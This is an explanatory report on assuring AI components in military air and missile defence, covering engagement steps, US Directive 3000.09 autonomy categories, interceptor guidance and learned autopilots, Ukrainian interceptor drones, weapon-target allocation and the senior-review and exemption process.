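# Assurance and human oversight of AI in military defence systems

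## What AI does in defence systems and what has to be assured

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will do what it should and not do what it should not in stated conditions. Armed forces need it for every weapon, but it is harder to get for systems that use artificial intelligence (AI). These systems now help to detect and classify threats, match weapons to targets, advise commanders and guide interceptors, the missiles or drones that a defender launches to destroy an incoming missile, drone or aircraft. Human oversight concerns which of these jobs a person must do, approve or at least watch, and whether that person can do so in practice.

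The US Department of Defense has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a KJZZ public-radio report on an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. The auditors surveyed officials from ten projects, and six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a June 2026 national security memorandum lists orders both to accelerate the adoption of AI and to assure that fielded systems are "robust, steerable, controllable".

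Air and missile defence best illustrates what such an order involves, because it has the longest record of automated engagement and leaves people the least time to decide.

### One engagement, step by step

An engagement, which soldiers also call a kill chain, is the sequence from detecting a target to firing on it and assessing the result. One example of a system built for engagements is Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system. According to CSIS's *Patriot*, a battery has a radar, an engagement control station, several launchers and vehicles for power and support, and newer Patriot variants can engage aircraft, cruise and ballistic missiles and loitering munitions (drones that circle before diving on a target).

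The radar sends out pulses, and software applies a fixed rule that counts any echo stronger than a threshold as a detection. A higher threshold puts fewer birds and less clutter on the display but delays detection of the missile. The software then joins successive detections into a track, an estimate of where the object is and how it is moving, using formulas that engineers wrote in advance.

Next the battery has to establish what the object is and whose it is. Older systems do this with rules about speed, height and trajectory, and about whether and how an aircraft's identification transponder replies. Patriot crews can leave identification to the software or do it by hand. Trained models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from examples instead of written rules, are most obviously attractive for classification. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*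 (2026) describes a kill chain for defence against drones in which identifying a drone's class and type and judging its intent are separate steps. The paper evaluates a recurrent neural network, a trained model suited to signals that change over time, for use in that chain.

Once a system has identified an object, it still has to assess how dangerous the object is. Threat ranking commonly uses explicit criteria. *A method of Risk Analysis and threat management using analytic hierarchy process* (2026) applies a technique in which people compare the importance of criteria two at a time, such as closing speed and distance, and a calculation turns their answers into weights. The weights may be poor, but anyone can read and challenge them.

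Research designs often combine rules and training at this point. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) starts with a degree of belief in each possible target type and sorts the types into three threat levels by their weapons, roles and strategic intent. It then trains a decision tree on the result and three rule-based features. The tree was right in 93% of test cases, but it assigned lower confidence to its correct answers than the paper's preferred method did, which matters to a crew deciding how far to trust a label. Target type can also be misleading. One target in the paper belonged to the least threatening level, but its behaviour strongly suggested a threat.

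Weapon assignment matches interceptors to threats. If each of ten interceptors could go to any of ten incoming missiles, there are ten billion possible allocations, and the battery may have only seconds to choose one. Conventional optimisation software usually makes the assignment. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) proposes using a language model for it, but this is research, not a fielded system.

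The next step is authorisation. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode a person approves the shot, and in its automatic mode the software proceeds unless a person stops it. After launch, guidance formulas convert measured positions into steering commands. In the last part of flight, many interceptors depend on a seeker, the sensor and processing in the nose that finds and follows the target. The seeker's processing may be rule-based or trained. Finally, radar and crew assess the result. Software can flag that a track has ended or broken up, and the person or software that authorised the first shot decides whether to fire again.

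Public argument about military AI concentrates on authorisation, but the operator who authorises sees a symbol with a label and a rank instead of the raw echo. A classification error therefore looks like a fact to the operator making the decision.

### Four kinds of system under one name

The term "AI" covers at least four kinds of military system, and a good record for one is weak evidence about the others.

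Rule-based automation is the oldest type. It includes Patriot, Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard system for tracking targets and guiding weapons, and Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships at close range. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) reports that the navy has deployed Phalanx since 1980. A person normally controls the gun directly and switches it to automatic when more threats arrive than a person can track. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons, considers its decades of use safe, most recently against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. But written rules don't guarantee safety. Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, and the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, all with conventional software.

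Trained perception is a model inside a sensor or seeker. Horowitz imagines an air-to-air missile that flies where no radio link works, switches on its seeker, finds its target with a computer-vision algorithm and cannot be recalled. He sees a smarter seeker as the only difference from today's radar-guided missiles. That seems fair as an account of who is responsible for the shot, but it considerably understates the change in what testers have to do. Such weapons are not all hypothetical. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that in February 2025 Russia deployed a drone, the V2U, which can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and engage targets with no operator involved. The claim that it is autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence.

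A decision-support system recommends targets or actions to people but does not itself release a weapon. Threat-ranking software is decision support whenever a person acts on the ranking. The main US policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012 and usually cited as Directive 3000.09, excludes systems that are not weapon systems. A standalone program that proposes targets therefore appears to be exempt from the policy's testing requirements, even where the program's list largely determines what a weapon hits.

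Language models and agents are the newest AI systems in defence, and they are used mostly in headquarters. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic says its models are used for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things. As of April 2026 there was no public evidence that the Pentagon had built any such frontier model into an autonomous weapon. Agents, which carry out several steps in a row, are hard to separate from decision support. Scale AI, a US company, markets "agentic warfare", in which software would plan, test and execute actions as well as process information, and Just Security finds it unclear where this would fall under the Pentagon's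 definitions.

### Who selects the target

Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons by what the operator does:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself while an operator can watch and stop it.
- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

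The directive's glossary treats operator-supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous ones, though most writers treat the two as separate categories. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 2026 to update the directive. No new text seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 definitions are still the ones to use.

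Journalists and scholars more often describe weapons by the human's place in a "loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates a human "in the loop" with a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" with an operator-supervised one, and "out of the loop" with an autonomous weapon that nobody supervises. It adds that the categories depend mainly on the operator's role, not on technical sophistication. Phalanx in automatic mode, a design more than forty years old, is therefore an autonomous weapon, while a missile with the most advanced trained seeker is semi-autonomous if it homes only on the aircraft that a pilot picked out.

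A single weapon can also change category when it is switched to a different mode. The psychologist John Hawley, who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s, wrote in a 2017 paper for the think tank CNAS that its semi-automatic mode is "very much an operator-in-the-loop system". He considered the automatic mode, in which the operator supervises, a significant jump from that.

Much depends on what counts as selecting a target. Under the directive, a particular flight of enemy aircraft is a specific target group, but a model of aircraft is not, so an operator who sends a weapon after any bomber of a given type has not selected a target. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive's wording leaves open whether the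 drones may hunt them one by one as members of the group the operator chose.

Horowitz would drop the loop vocabulary because, he argues, it implies continuous supervision that even ordinary guided missiles never had. He also points out that the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive, which instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment by authorising a weapon before launch. He is right about the text, and the Congressional Research Service reads it the same way. However, the requirement is vague because "appropriate" has no formal definition. "In" and "on" the loop are still useful for describing a single step of an engagement, such as authorisation.

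A weapon's users may let it do less than it is able to do. Anduril, a US defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission by itself, and the company has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". Yet Just Security, drawing on a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, reports that once the drone has identified a potential target, an operator must still decide whether to engage or abort. The drone can act alone, but its design and operating procedure reportedly make it semi-autonomous in use. An assessor therefore has to assess the drone together with the rule that an operator must approve each engagement. If a commander later lifts that rule, much of the evidence will no longer apply even though the hardware is unchanged, because every earlier trial had a person catching errors at the last step.

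### What the terms of assurance mean

Directive 3000.09 requires "sufficient confidence" in a weapon and calls for rigorous verification and validation, but it does not define verification, validation or assurance. In the usual engineering sense, which is adequate here, verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specified system serves its real purpose.

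Software can pass every verification test and still fail validation. For example, a specification might require the software to label every object in a fast, steep descent as a ballistic missile. Testers verify the software by feeding it such tracks and confirming that the label appears. To validate it, they have to find out whether friendly aircraft ever descend like that, and what a crew does on seeing the label.

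The operating envelope is the set of stated conditions (targets, weather, clutter, jamming, friendly traffic) in which a system is claimed to work. Without one, a claim such as "the classifier is 93% accurate" has no definite meaning. Trials against lone aircraft over a desert range are not evidence of how a system would perform in a crowded civil air corridor. Under the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, an AI capability should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested and assured within those uses throughout its life.

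Assurance has to cover both firing on friendly aircraft and failing to stop incoming missiles. A battery that never fires avoids the first error but lets every missile through. The Department of Defense directive defines failure so that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, which a battery that never fires would not do. The directive gives no number for the acceptable level, so somebody has to decide what it is.

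### Why trained components strain ordinary weapons testing

With rule-based software, an engineer can find the line of code that sets a threshold and test just above and below it. A trained model's behaviour instead depends on many numerical weights that training adjusted to fit examples, and an engineer cannot normally tell from reading the weights what the model will do with a new input. The training data, including anything its collectors left out, is part of the model's specification.

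Testers cannot try every possible input. Even for a small seeker image of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images has more than 9,800 digits. Most of them are noise that no seeker will ever record, but nobody can list the ones that matter. Testers must therefore use a sample, which supports conclusions only about conditions that resemble those sampled.

An opponent will try to make conditions different from those in testing. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to function against "adaptive adversaries", and it lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. Such adversaries undermine ordinary reliability statistics. If a seeker mistakes one decoy in a hundred for a real target, the error rate stays at 1% only while the enemy sends a mixture of decoys. An enemy who discovers which decoy works will send only that kind, and the error rate will rise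 well above 1%.

The natural response to a new decoy is to retrain the model, and the directive requires tests that algorithms can be reprogrammed rapidly on new data. But a retrained model is partly a new system, so some of the evidence already collected no longer applies to it. According to the Congressional Research Service, a system must be tested again when machine learning changes its operating state.

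None of this requires a separate standard for AI. Horowitz maintains that developers of autonomous weapons, like the makers of any weapon, need only prove that their weapons work and that forces can use them lawfully. Even so, that proof may be much harder to produce for autonomous weapons. Horowitz partly concedes this when he observes that autonomy is easier to justify in "cleaner" surroundings. He considers ships and aircraft plausible candidates for autonomy, but an autonomous tank among the hardest things to build and test.

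### The questions an assessor has to answer

An assessor first establishes how the interceptor is guided to its target, how the software allocates weapons, and which parts of this can be settled by calculation before anyone fires a shot. The next step is to establish what the machine may do without a person and who has the authority to allow it. Where a person remains in charge, the assessor checks whether that person can supervise the machine with the display and training provided, in the seconds available.

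It makes sense to plan trials only once those answers are known, because they determine what the trials must cover. The next questions are which tests to run, in which conditions and against what kind of opponent, and then whether the results are enough for the decision at hand.

Other questions are mainly about institutions. What can an armed force inspect or change when a few companies own the models? Who notices, after fielding, that the software, the enemy or the way the system is used has changed since testing? Can Congress, auditors and independent testers find out whether the Pentagon did this work properly? What do other governments and international bodies require? After working through all these questions, the assessor can say which claims about the system the evidence supports and which are still open.

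## How interceptors are guided and weapons assigned

Most homing missiles steer by a short formula that involves no machine learning, so engineers can work out much about an interceptor by calculation. Trained models are used elsewhere in the system, mostly to find the target and distinguish it from everything else in view. Assigning weapons to targets is also ordinary mathematics, but the answers depend heavily on numbers that somebody has to supply.

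### Proportional navigation

Sailors know that if another ship stays on the same bearing while it gets closer, the two will collide. An interceptor uses the same fact in reverse. It steers to stop the line of sight, the imaginary line from interceptor to target, from turning. This rule is proportional navigation:

*commanded acceleration = N × closing speed × rate of turn of the line of sight*

The designers choose N, a fixed number usually between 3 and 5. With N = 4, a closing speed of 1,000 m/s and a line of sight turning at 0.01 radians (a little over half a degree) per second, the commanded acceleration is 40 m/s², or about 4 g, in the direction the line is turning.

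If that interceptor is five seconds from its target and neither changes course, it will miss by about 250 metres (closing speed times the line of sight's turn rate times the square of the time left). As the interceptor corrects its course, the line of sight turns more slowly and the command shrinks. Against a target flying straight, an interceptor that responds instantly needs only a quarter of the initial command by the halfway point, which leaves most of its turning ability for the end.

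The rule needs only two measurements and no knowledge of what the target is or where it is going, so training data could do little to improve it. Early Sidewinder air-to-air missiles implemented it with a spinning mirror and simple electronics. Engineers can also calculate its limits on paper. With N = 4, for instance, an interceptor chasing a target that holds a steady 4 g turn will eventually have to pull 8 g.

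Newer guidance laws don't seem to gain much in easy conditions. *Feedback Linearization-based Guidance Law for Guaranteed Interception* (2025) compared two new laws with the classical one, proportional navigation, over many randomised simulations. Proportional navigation missed by 0.81 m on average and failed in 0.05% of runs, while the better of the new laws missed by 0.79 m and failed in 0.04%. The simulations treated both vehicles as points, which leaves out the delay before a real airframe turns, and they counted any miss under 10 m as a success. That threshold might suit a warhead that bursts near its target, but not an interceptor that has to hit it. *Many-vs-Many Missile Guidance via Virtual Targets* (2025) proposes a new method for steering a group of interceptors towards predicted target positions, but the method still switches to proportional navigation for the last stretch, partly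 because a small computer can update it 40 times a second.

The guidance rule works poorly against a target that keeps reversing its turns, because the interceptor is always correcting for a manoeuvre that is already over. If the correction requires more acceleration than the airframe can deliver, the interceptor misses. Flight data would show the commanded acceleration at its limit just before the miss, and larger misses against targets that manoeuvred harder.

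### Guidance learned in a simulator

Researchers study reinforcement learning for interceptors mainly because targets dodge. The method trains a neural network by trial and error, usually in a simulator, with a numerical reward for good results. Gaudet (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets*, keeps proportional navigation with N = 4 but replaces the autopilot, the layer beneath it that turns acceleration commands into fin movements. The simulated targets fly at 3,000 to 4,000 m/s. The interceptor must destroy them by collision, which Gaudet takes to mean a miss of less than 25 cm, and it must steer in very thin air using only its fins.

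The standard autopilot is the type used on most current missiles of this kind, and each result comes from 5,000 simulated runs. When the target does not dodge and the simulator adds no disturbances, both the standard and the learned autopilot hit every time. With a dodging target, some error in the aerodynamic model and slight bending of the seeker's signal by the nose cone, the learned autopilot hits in 95% of runs and the standard one in 70%. Nearly all of the gap comes from targets that weave or jink. Against a simpler turn the two are almost level, at 99% and 98%, but against weaving the standard autopilot drops to 47% and the learned one stays at 95%.

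Gaudet tested the autopilots only in simulation, and the simulator gave each one the target's exact relative velocity, which a real seeker has to estimate. When the nose cone bends the signal ten times as much, the learned autopilot's hit rate falls to 27% and the standard one's to 11%, so the quality of the nose cone could matter more than the choice of software.

Certification is harder to judge. Engineers can calculate stability margins for the standard autopilot, but only for a simplified, linear model of the missile. Gaudet argues that these margins guarantee little at hypersonic speed, so either design needs extensive simulation before a flight test. That is fair, but certification would then depend heavily on the same simulator in which the network was trained. Gaudet also tested a compromise in which a network only adjusts the standard autopilot's settings. This version hit its target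 in 80% of runs, and an assessor might well prefer it because designers could limit the adjustments to keep the calculated margins.

Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, built and flew a small propeller-driven interceptor with a camera in its nose and a trained network that directly sets the throttle and control surfaces. In simulation against strongly manoeuvring targets, the network intercepted 78% of the time, compared with 54% for proportional navigation and 62% for pure pursuit, a simpler rule that keeps the nose pointed at the target. Against targets flying straight at 20 m/s, the fastest in the trials, pure pursuit intercepted 92% of the time and the network 70%. Those speeds were partly outside the range the network was trained on.

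For the first flights, software inserted an imaginary target into the camera data. When that target was moving, four of eight attempts came within 3 m, the distance that counted as an interception in simulation. The group then sent the drone after a real aircraft six times and counted three interceptions. The target's flight log had failed 17 seconds after launch, so the group estimated distances from video. The estimated closest distances for the three interceptions were 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 m, none clearly within the 3 m standard. However, the pilots took over each time to prevent a collision, and the true distances may have been smaller. The group did not fly the two classical rules for comparison.

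The flight tests succeeded, but the interceptor is still far from being a usable weapon. The target flew at roughly 15 m/s (54 km/h), and the interceptor's top speed is about 144 km/h. Van Hamersveld and colleagues put the speed of the Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia launches at Ukraine, above 250 km/h. After the flights, they also found an error in the simulator that had made turning about twice as hard as it should have been. They take the successful flights as a sign of robustness, and they may be right, but the flights also show that a learned controller can pass flight tests before anyone notices an error in the physics it was trained on. They also could not explain why the network constantly swings the rudder from side to side, although they tested several theories.

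### Finding the right object

In the first of the six real chases, the interceptor went after a bird or another aircraft instead of its target. The people on the ground had also mistaken it for the target when they switched the controller on. The training simulator had included noise, delays and missed detections but no false detections, so the network had not been trained on chasing the wrong object. It kept the interceptor flying normally even after 3.7 seconds without a detection.

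A trained seeker typically draws a box around anything that looks like a target and gives the box a confidence score. In this design, software accepted every box with a score above 0.3 and then discarded the score. In the log of another chase, the estimated range started at 12 m, rose to 54 m and fell to 4 m, which suggests that the detector had switched between objects. Sudden jumps in range or apparent size are easy to look for in any seeker's records.

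Unfamiliar targets are harder to catch this way, because a network can confidently label something it has never seen. A seeker trained on propeller-driven Shaheds may overlook a jet version, or may label a friendly drone of similar shape as hostile. Such errors may hardly change the average score, so testers will see them only if they record results separately for each type of target, including types that the developers kept out of the training data.

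Glare produces a clearer pattern of failures. Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) reports that Russia has fitted some drones with rear-facing infrared spotlights to blind the pilots of pursuing interceptors. The spotlights would presumably also blind a network using the same camera as the pilot. Detections would stop at close range when the interceptor approached from behind but continue when it approached from other directions. Failures caused by sun glare would cluster by time of day and heading.

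Attackers use decoys to fool the classifier. The same article, citing the Ukrainian outlet Defence-UA, reports that foam-and-plywood drones make up about a third of Russia's mass attacks. The problem is harder with ballistic missiles, and it matters most for systems that defend against long-range missiles, such as the planned US Golden Dome. A missile can release light decoys alongside its warhead, and above the atmosphere they all travel together because there is no air to slow the lighter objects. The defender has to look for small differences in temperature, shape, radar echo and wobble. The decoys fall behind when the objects re-enter the atmosphere, but by then the defender has little time left.

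A trained model can combine such clues, but it needs realistic examples, and recordings of an enemy's best decoys are unlikely to be available. If one warhead travels with nine decoys and the model labels each object correctly 90% of the time, then on average half of the objects it labels as warheads are decoys. In one attack out of ten it labels the real warhead a decoy, and a battery that relies on the label doesn't fire at it. Extra interceptors can make up for shots wasted on decoys, but not for a warhead that the battery never fires at. In test data, the first error appears as interceptors fired at harmless objects, and the second as a warhead landing at the end of a track that the software had labelled a decoy.

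Even a perfect classifier can be given the wrong track. Gaudet, Durant and Furfaro (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Target Jerk Estimation in Interceptor Homing Phase*, describe the usual sequence, in which a ground radar tracks both interceptor and target and sends the interceptor periodic updates until the seeker takes over. Homing works only from a certain set of starting positions, speeds and headings, called the "basket".

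The seeker on a cheap interceptor drone can find a target only within a small area. Van Hamersveld and colleagues put the typical error of a ground radar at a few hundred metres. Their interceptor's camera has a 60-degree field of view, so at a distance of 500 m it covers less than 290 m to either side. A radar error of 300 m to one side puts the target out of view, and the seeker may then lock on to something else. When this happens, the seeker's first measurement differs from the radar's prediction by more than their combined margins of error. In a larger attack, two interceptors may also converge on one target while another target gets none.

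The seeker can also lose a correct track. Most interceptors estimate the target's motion with a Kalman filter, which repeatedly predicts the next measurement and uses the difference between the two to correct its estimate. Gaudet and colleagues explain that a manoeuvre outside the filter's assumptions can make it underestimate its own error, until its estimate drifts away from the target. When this happens, the logged measurements repeatedly fall outside the filter's error bounds. They trained a network to estimate how quickly the target's acceleration is changing and feed this into the filter. The filter's equations stay the same, which they expect to simplify certification. This work was also done in simulation.

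### Interceptor drones in Ukraine

Terminal homing is used against more targets in Ukraine than anywhere else. In a typical interception, radar or acoustic sensors direct a pilot towards an incoming drone, and the pilot steers an interceptor into it or detonates a charge nearby. Jamming can cut the pilot's radio link to the interceptor in flight, but with terminal homing, the interceptor's own seeker guides it the rest of the way without the link.

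UNIAN's *Дрони почнуть боротися з дронами*, a Ukrainian summary of a New York Times report, describes one such drone, the P1-Sun Long, made by SkyFall. Developers trained its recognition software on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions. In a demonstration, the software spotted an imitation Shahed well before the pilot did. After the operator confirms the attack, the drone guides itself. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says one company's technology automates 95% of the interception process, though it is unclear what the percentage measures.

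The American Merops works similarly. According to Military Times' *Video purportedly shows Ukrainian unit running down Russian Shahed* (2026), it costs about $15,000, flies at up to 280 km/h and uses its own sensors to home in on targets when jamming cuts its links. US general Curtis King said in November 2025 that it accounted for at least 40% of all Shaheds destroyed in Ukraine. Its German production partner claims that Merops has destroyed more than 4,000 Russian drones. Neither figure shows how many interceptors missed.

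Reported hit rates for interceptor drones as a whole vary widely. President Volodymyr Zelensky told Fox News in late 2025 that they succeed more than 60% of the time on average. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that in February 2026 they flew about 6,300 sorties and destroyed more than 1,500 drones, or about 24% per sortie. Both could be true if many sorties never get near a target. The difference matters a lot to a planner, because two independent attempts at 60% would let 16% of targets through, while two at 24% would let through 58%.

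None of these figures separates interceptors that guided themselves from those that a pilot flew all the way. In March 2026 the drone commander of Lazar's Group, one of Ukraine's most effective interceptor units, told Military Times that his pilots mostly fly by hand: "AI features are nice, but sometimes they just aren't working." In LB.ua's *Сам дрон це лише патрон* (2026), a project leader at the Ukrainian charity Dignitas recalls companies asking his team to test interceptors that could not even fly properly. He praises Merops as a better example, but its maker tightly restricts information about it, including photographs.

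The most informative flights may leave the fewest records. Homing software matters most after the link is lost, when the interceptor stops sending video, and a successful interceptor destroys itself and any data stored on board. The military reportedly attributed a failure in a Romanian test of Merops in April 2026 to "target maneuvering", which could mean two things that a better record could help distinguish. If the seeker held its lock while the steering command was at its limit, the guidance or the airframe was at fault, but if detections stopped first, the problem was the seeker.

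Interception rates for the whole of Ukraine's air defence cover guns, missiles, aircraft and often jamming, but they still help show how a new type of target affects interception. Kossov (2026), in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*, puts the overall rate at 80.2% in December 2025 and 90% in March 2026. Russia then began using jet-powered Shaheds in large numbers. UNN's *Ukrainian interceptors are already shooting down more than half of jet-powered "Shaheds"*, citing the outlet Defense Express, reports that Ukraine stopped about 55% of more than 2,730 jet drones in September 2026, compared with over 90% of ordinary ones.

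Other official figures for jet drones are higher. UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones* cites General Staff figures of nearly 60% over three months and up to 80% in single attacks. NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* reports an air force claim of 84% for 30 September. The longer averages deserve more weight, since a record day is a poor guide to later ones. Speed probably explains most of the drop, rather than recognition, but either cause would have the same effect on an average. If jet drones made up a tenth of an attack, a fall from 90% to 55% against them would lower the overall rate only to 86.5%, which could be mistaken for normal week-to-week variation.

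### Assigning weapons to targets

*Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) describes the usual goal of weapon assignment as minimising the expected value of the targets that survive. For a defender, this is the expected harm from attackers that get through. Software multiplies the harm each attacker would do by the chance that every shot at it misses, adds up the results, and looks for the allocation with the lowest total. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) calculates the chance that a whole salvo misses by multiplying the chances that each shot misses, which is valid only if the shots are independent.

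If each shot has a 0.8 chance of killing its target, two independent shots at the same attacker both miss 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Against 20 attackers, the chance of stopping every one is therefore 0.96²⁰, or about 44%. A third shot at each attacker raises this to 85% but uses 60 interceptors instead of 40.

The battery can save interceptors by firing one, checking the result and firing again only after a miss. Leakage stays at 4%, but the average number of interceptors fired at 20 attackers drops from 40 to 24. This requires time for a second shot and a correct assessment of the first. If the radar reports one miss in ten as a hit, leakage rises to 5.6%, and some of the attackers that get through are logged as destroyed.

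The best allocation depends as much on the values planners assign to the defended sites as on the probabilities. If two interceptors are available against two attackers, one may be heading for a hospital valued at 10 and the other for a depot. If the depot's value is below 2, the best allocation uses both interceptors to protect the hospital and leaves the depot undefended. If it is above 2, each site gets one interceptor. No trial can show whether the depot should count as 1 or 3, so someone with the authority to make that judgement has to set the value before the attack.

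Military Times reports that a Patriot interceptor costs over $3 million and a Shahed as little as $35,000. Software that only minimises leakage will fire the Patriot whenever one is available. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* therefore treats the cost of the weapons as a second objective. The output is a set of options in which less leakage always costs more, and choosing among them is a policy decision.

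The assignment problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) gives a few seconds as the typical time available, so users often have to accept an approximate answer. Testers can at least compare the software's answers with those from an exhaustive search on small cases. They also need to know how often the software revises its plan. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* describes systems that keep an assignment for the whole mission or change it only at set moments. If a target turns between updates, its interceptor may no longer be able to reach it, and testers will see in the data interceptors chasing targets that a neighbouring interceptor could have hit.

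The assumption that shots are independent is probably the most dangerous part of the calculation. If the seeker cannot recognise one attacker in ten, and each shot at any other attacker succeeds 89% of the time, the average kill chance is still 0.8. However, firing two shots at each attacker now lets through about 11% of them instead of 4%, and the chance of stopping all 20 falls from 44% to about 9%. The overall hit rate is unchanged, but after a first miss, the second shot would succeed less than half the time instead of 80%. Testers who fire only once at each target cannot detect this problem.

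Gaudet estimates that it would take 2.5 interceptors with the standard autopilot to match one with the learned autopilot, also assuming that each interceptor's chance of missing is independent of the others. If a target's weave defeats the standard autopilot once, it may well defeat it again, so the true number could be higher.

### How much time there is

The time available for a decision follows from range and speed:

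*decision time = (detection range − interception range) ÷ target speed − interceptor's flight time*

A drone flying at 70 m/s (about 250 km/h) straight towards the launcher covers 15 km in 214 seconds. That is how long the defenders have if their radar detects it at 20 km and they want to hit it at least 5 km out. An interceptor as fast as a Merops needs 64 of those seconds to fly 5 km, which leaves about 150 seconds to identify the drone, choose a weapon and approve the shot.

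Suppose a radar has a track on a ballistic missile at 100 km, and the interception has to happen at 20 km. At 3,000 m/s, the missile covers the 80 km in 27 seconds. An interceptor averaging 2,000 m/s needs 10 seconds to reach the interception point, which leaves 17 seconds for everything else. If the missile travels at 4,000 m/s, only 10 seconds remain. The ranges are illustrative, and a real radar may do better or worse, but the crew would not have minutes at these speeds if the radar first detected the missile at about this distance.

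The interceptor's flight time does not shrink when the target flies faster, so doubling the target's speed cuts decision time by more than half. For the drone in the example, it would fall from 150 seconds to 43. *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports a steeper fall for Ukraine's mobile fire groups, whose reaction time can drop from about a minute to as little as six seconds against the faster Russian drones.

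The time available also determines whether a battery can wait to see if its first shot worked. If an interceptor misses the slow drone at 5 km, 71 seconds remain before impact. If one misses the ballistic missile at 20 km, less than seven seconds remain, so the crew will usually have to launch both interceptors before knowing the result of the first. Final homing is even shorter. *Kill-Probability-Maximization Guidance* (2026) simulates an interceptor and a missile flying towards each other, each at 2,500 m/s, and this phase lasts about three seconds. A person who sees the seeker turn towards the wrong object during this phase has almost no chance of stopping it.

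## Deciding what the machine may do without a person

Nobody can correct an interceptor in its last few seconds of flight, so armed forces have to decide beforehand which choices to leave to it. For US weapons, Directive 3000.09 sets out the process, which sorts weapons into categories and requires some of them to pass two reviews by very senior officials. When the Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, Michael Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

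### From classification to waiver

The service that wants a weapon first works out whether the directive applies. The directive does not cover cyber tools, mines, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand, such as by wire. For any other weapon, the service asks who selects the target. A weapon with several modes counts as autonomous if any of them is autonomous.

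Next come the exemptions. The Department of Defense directive excuses four kinds of weapon from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against attacks that leave little time or come in overwhelming numbers, provided the weapons select only materiel (equipment) as targets;
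- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of electronic attack.

Air defence depends mainly on the exemption for bases and crewed platforms. It covers Phalanx on a warship and Patriot in automatic mode at an airfield, and the launcher doesn't have to be at the base it protects. The exemption makes sense because crews have so little time to react, but it covers Patriot even though Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003. It removes only the need for approval by senior officials, and the directive's rules on testing, training and legal review still apply.

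The directive is less clear about who checks that a weapon qualifies for exemption from senior review. It calls for a written determination before development and another before fielding, but doesn't say who must sign them. A working group of officials from across the Pentagon will advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only if the service asks. A service can apparently classify its own weapon as exempt without anyone outside it agreeing.

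A weapon outside the exemptions needs approval twice. The first approval comes before formal development, which for a large programme means before the Pentagon commits to full engineering work. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They review the design and plans to check that commanders and operators will be able to exercise appropriate judgment, and that the weapon will keep its engagements within the intended time and area or else stop and request human input. They also check that its method of selecting targets accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target, that adequate test plans exist, and that lawyers have finished a preliminary review.

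Before the weapon is fielded, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment signs in place of the research under secretary, and the other two officials sign again, this time on the basis of results. Testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to defeat it. Developers must have shown that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and the service must have a way to notice changes in the surroundings, the input data or the way people use the weapon. Lawyers must have completed a full review. Two offices with obvious expertise do not sign and only have seats on the working group that supports the signatories. They are the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who oversees operational testing independently of the services, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which issues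 guidance on testing AI.

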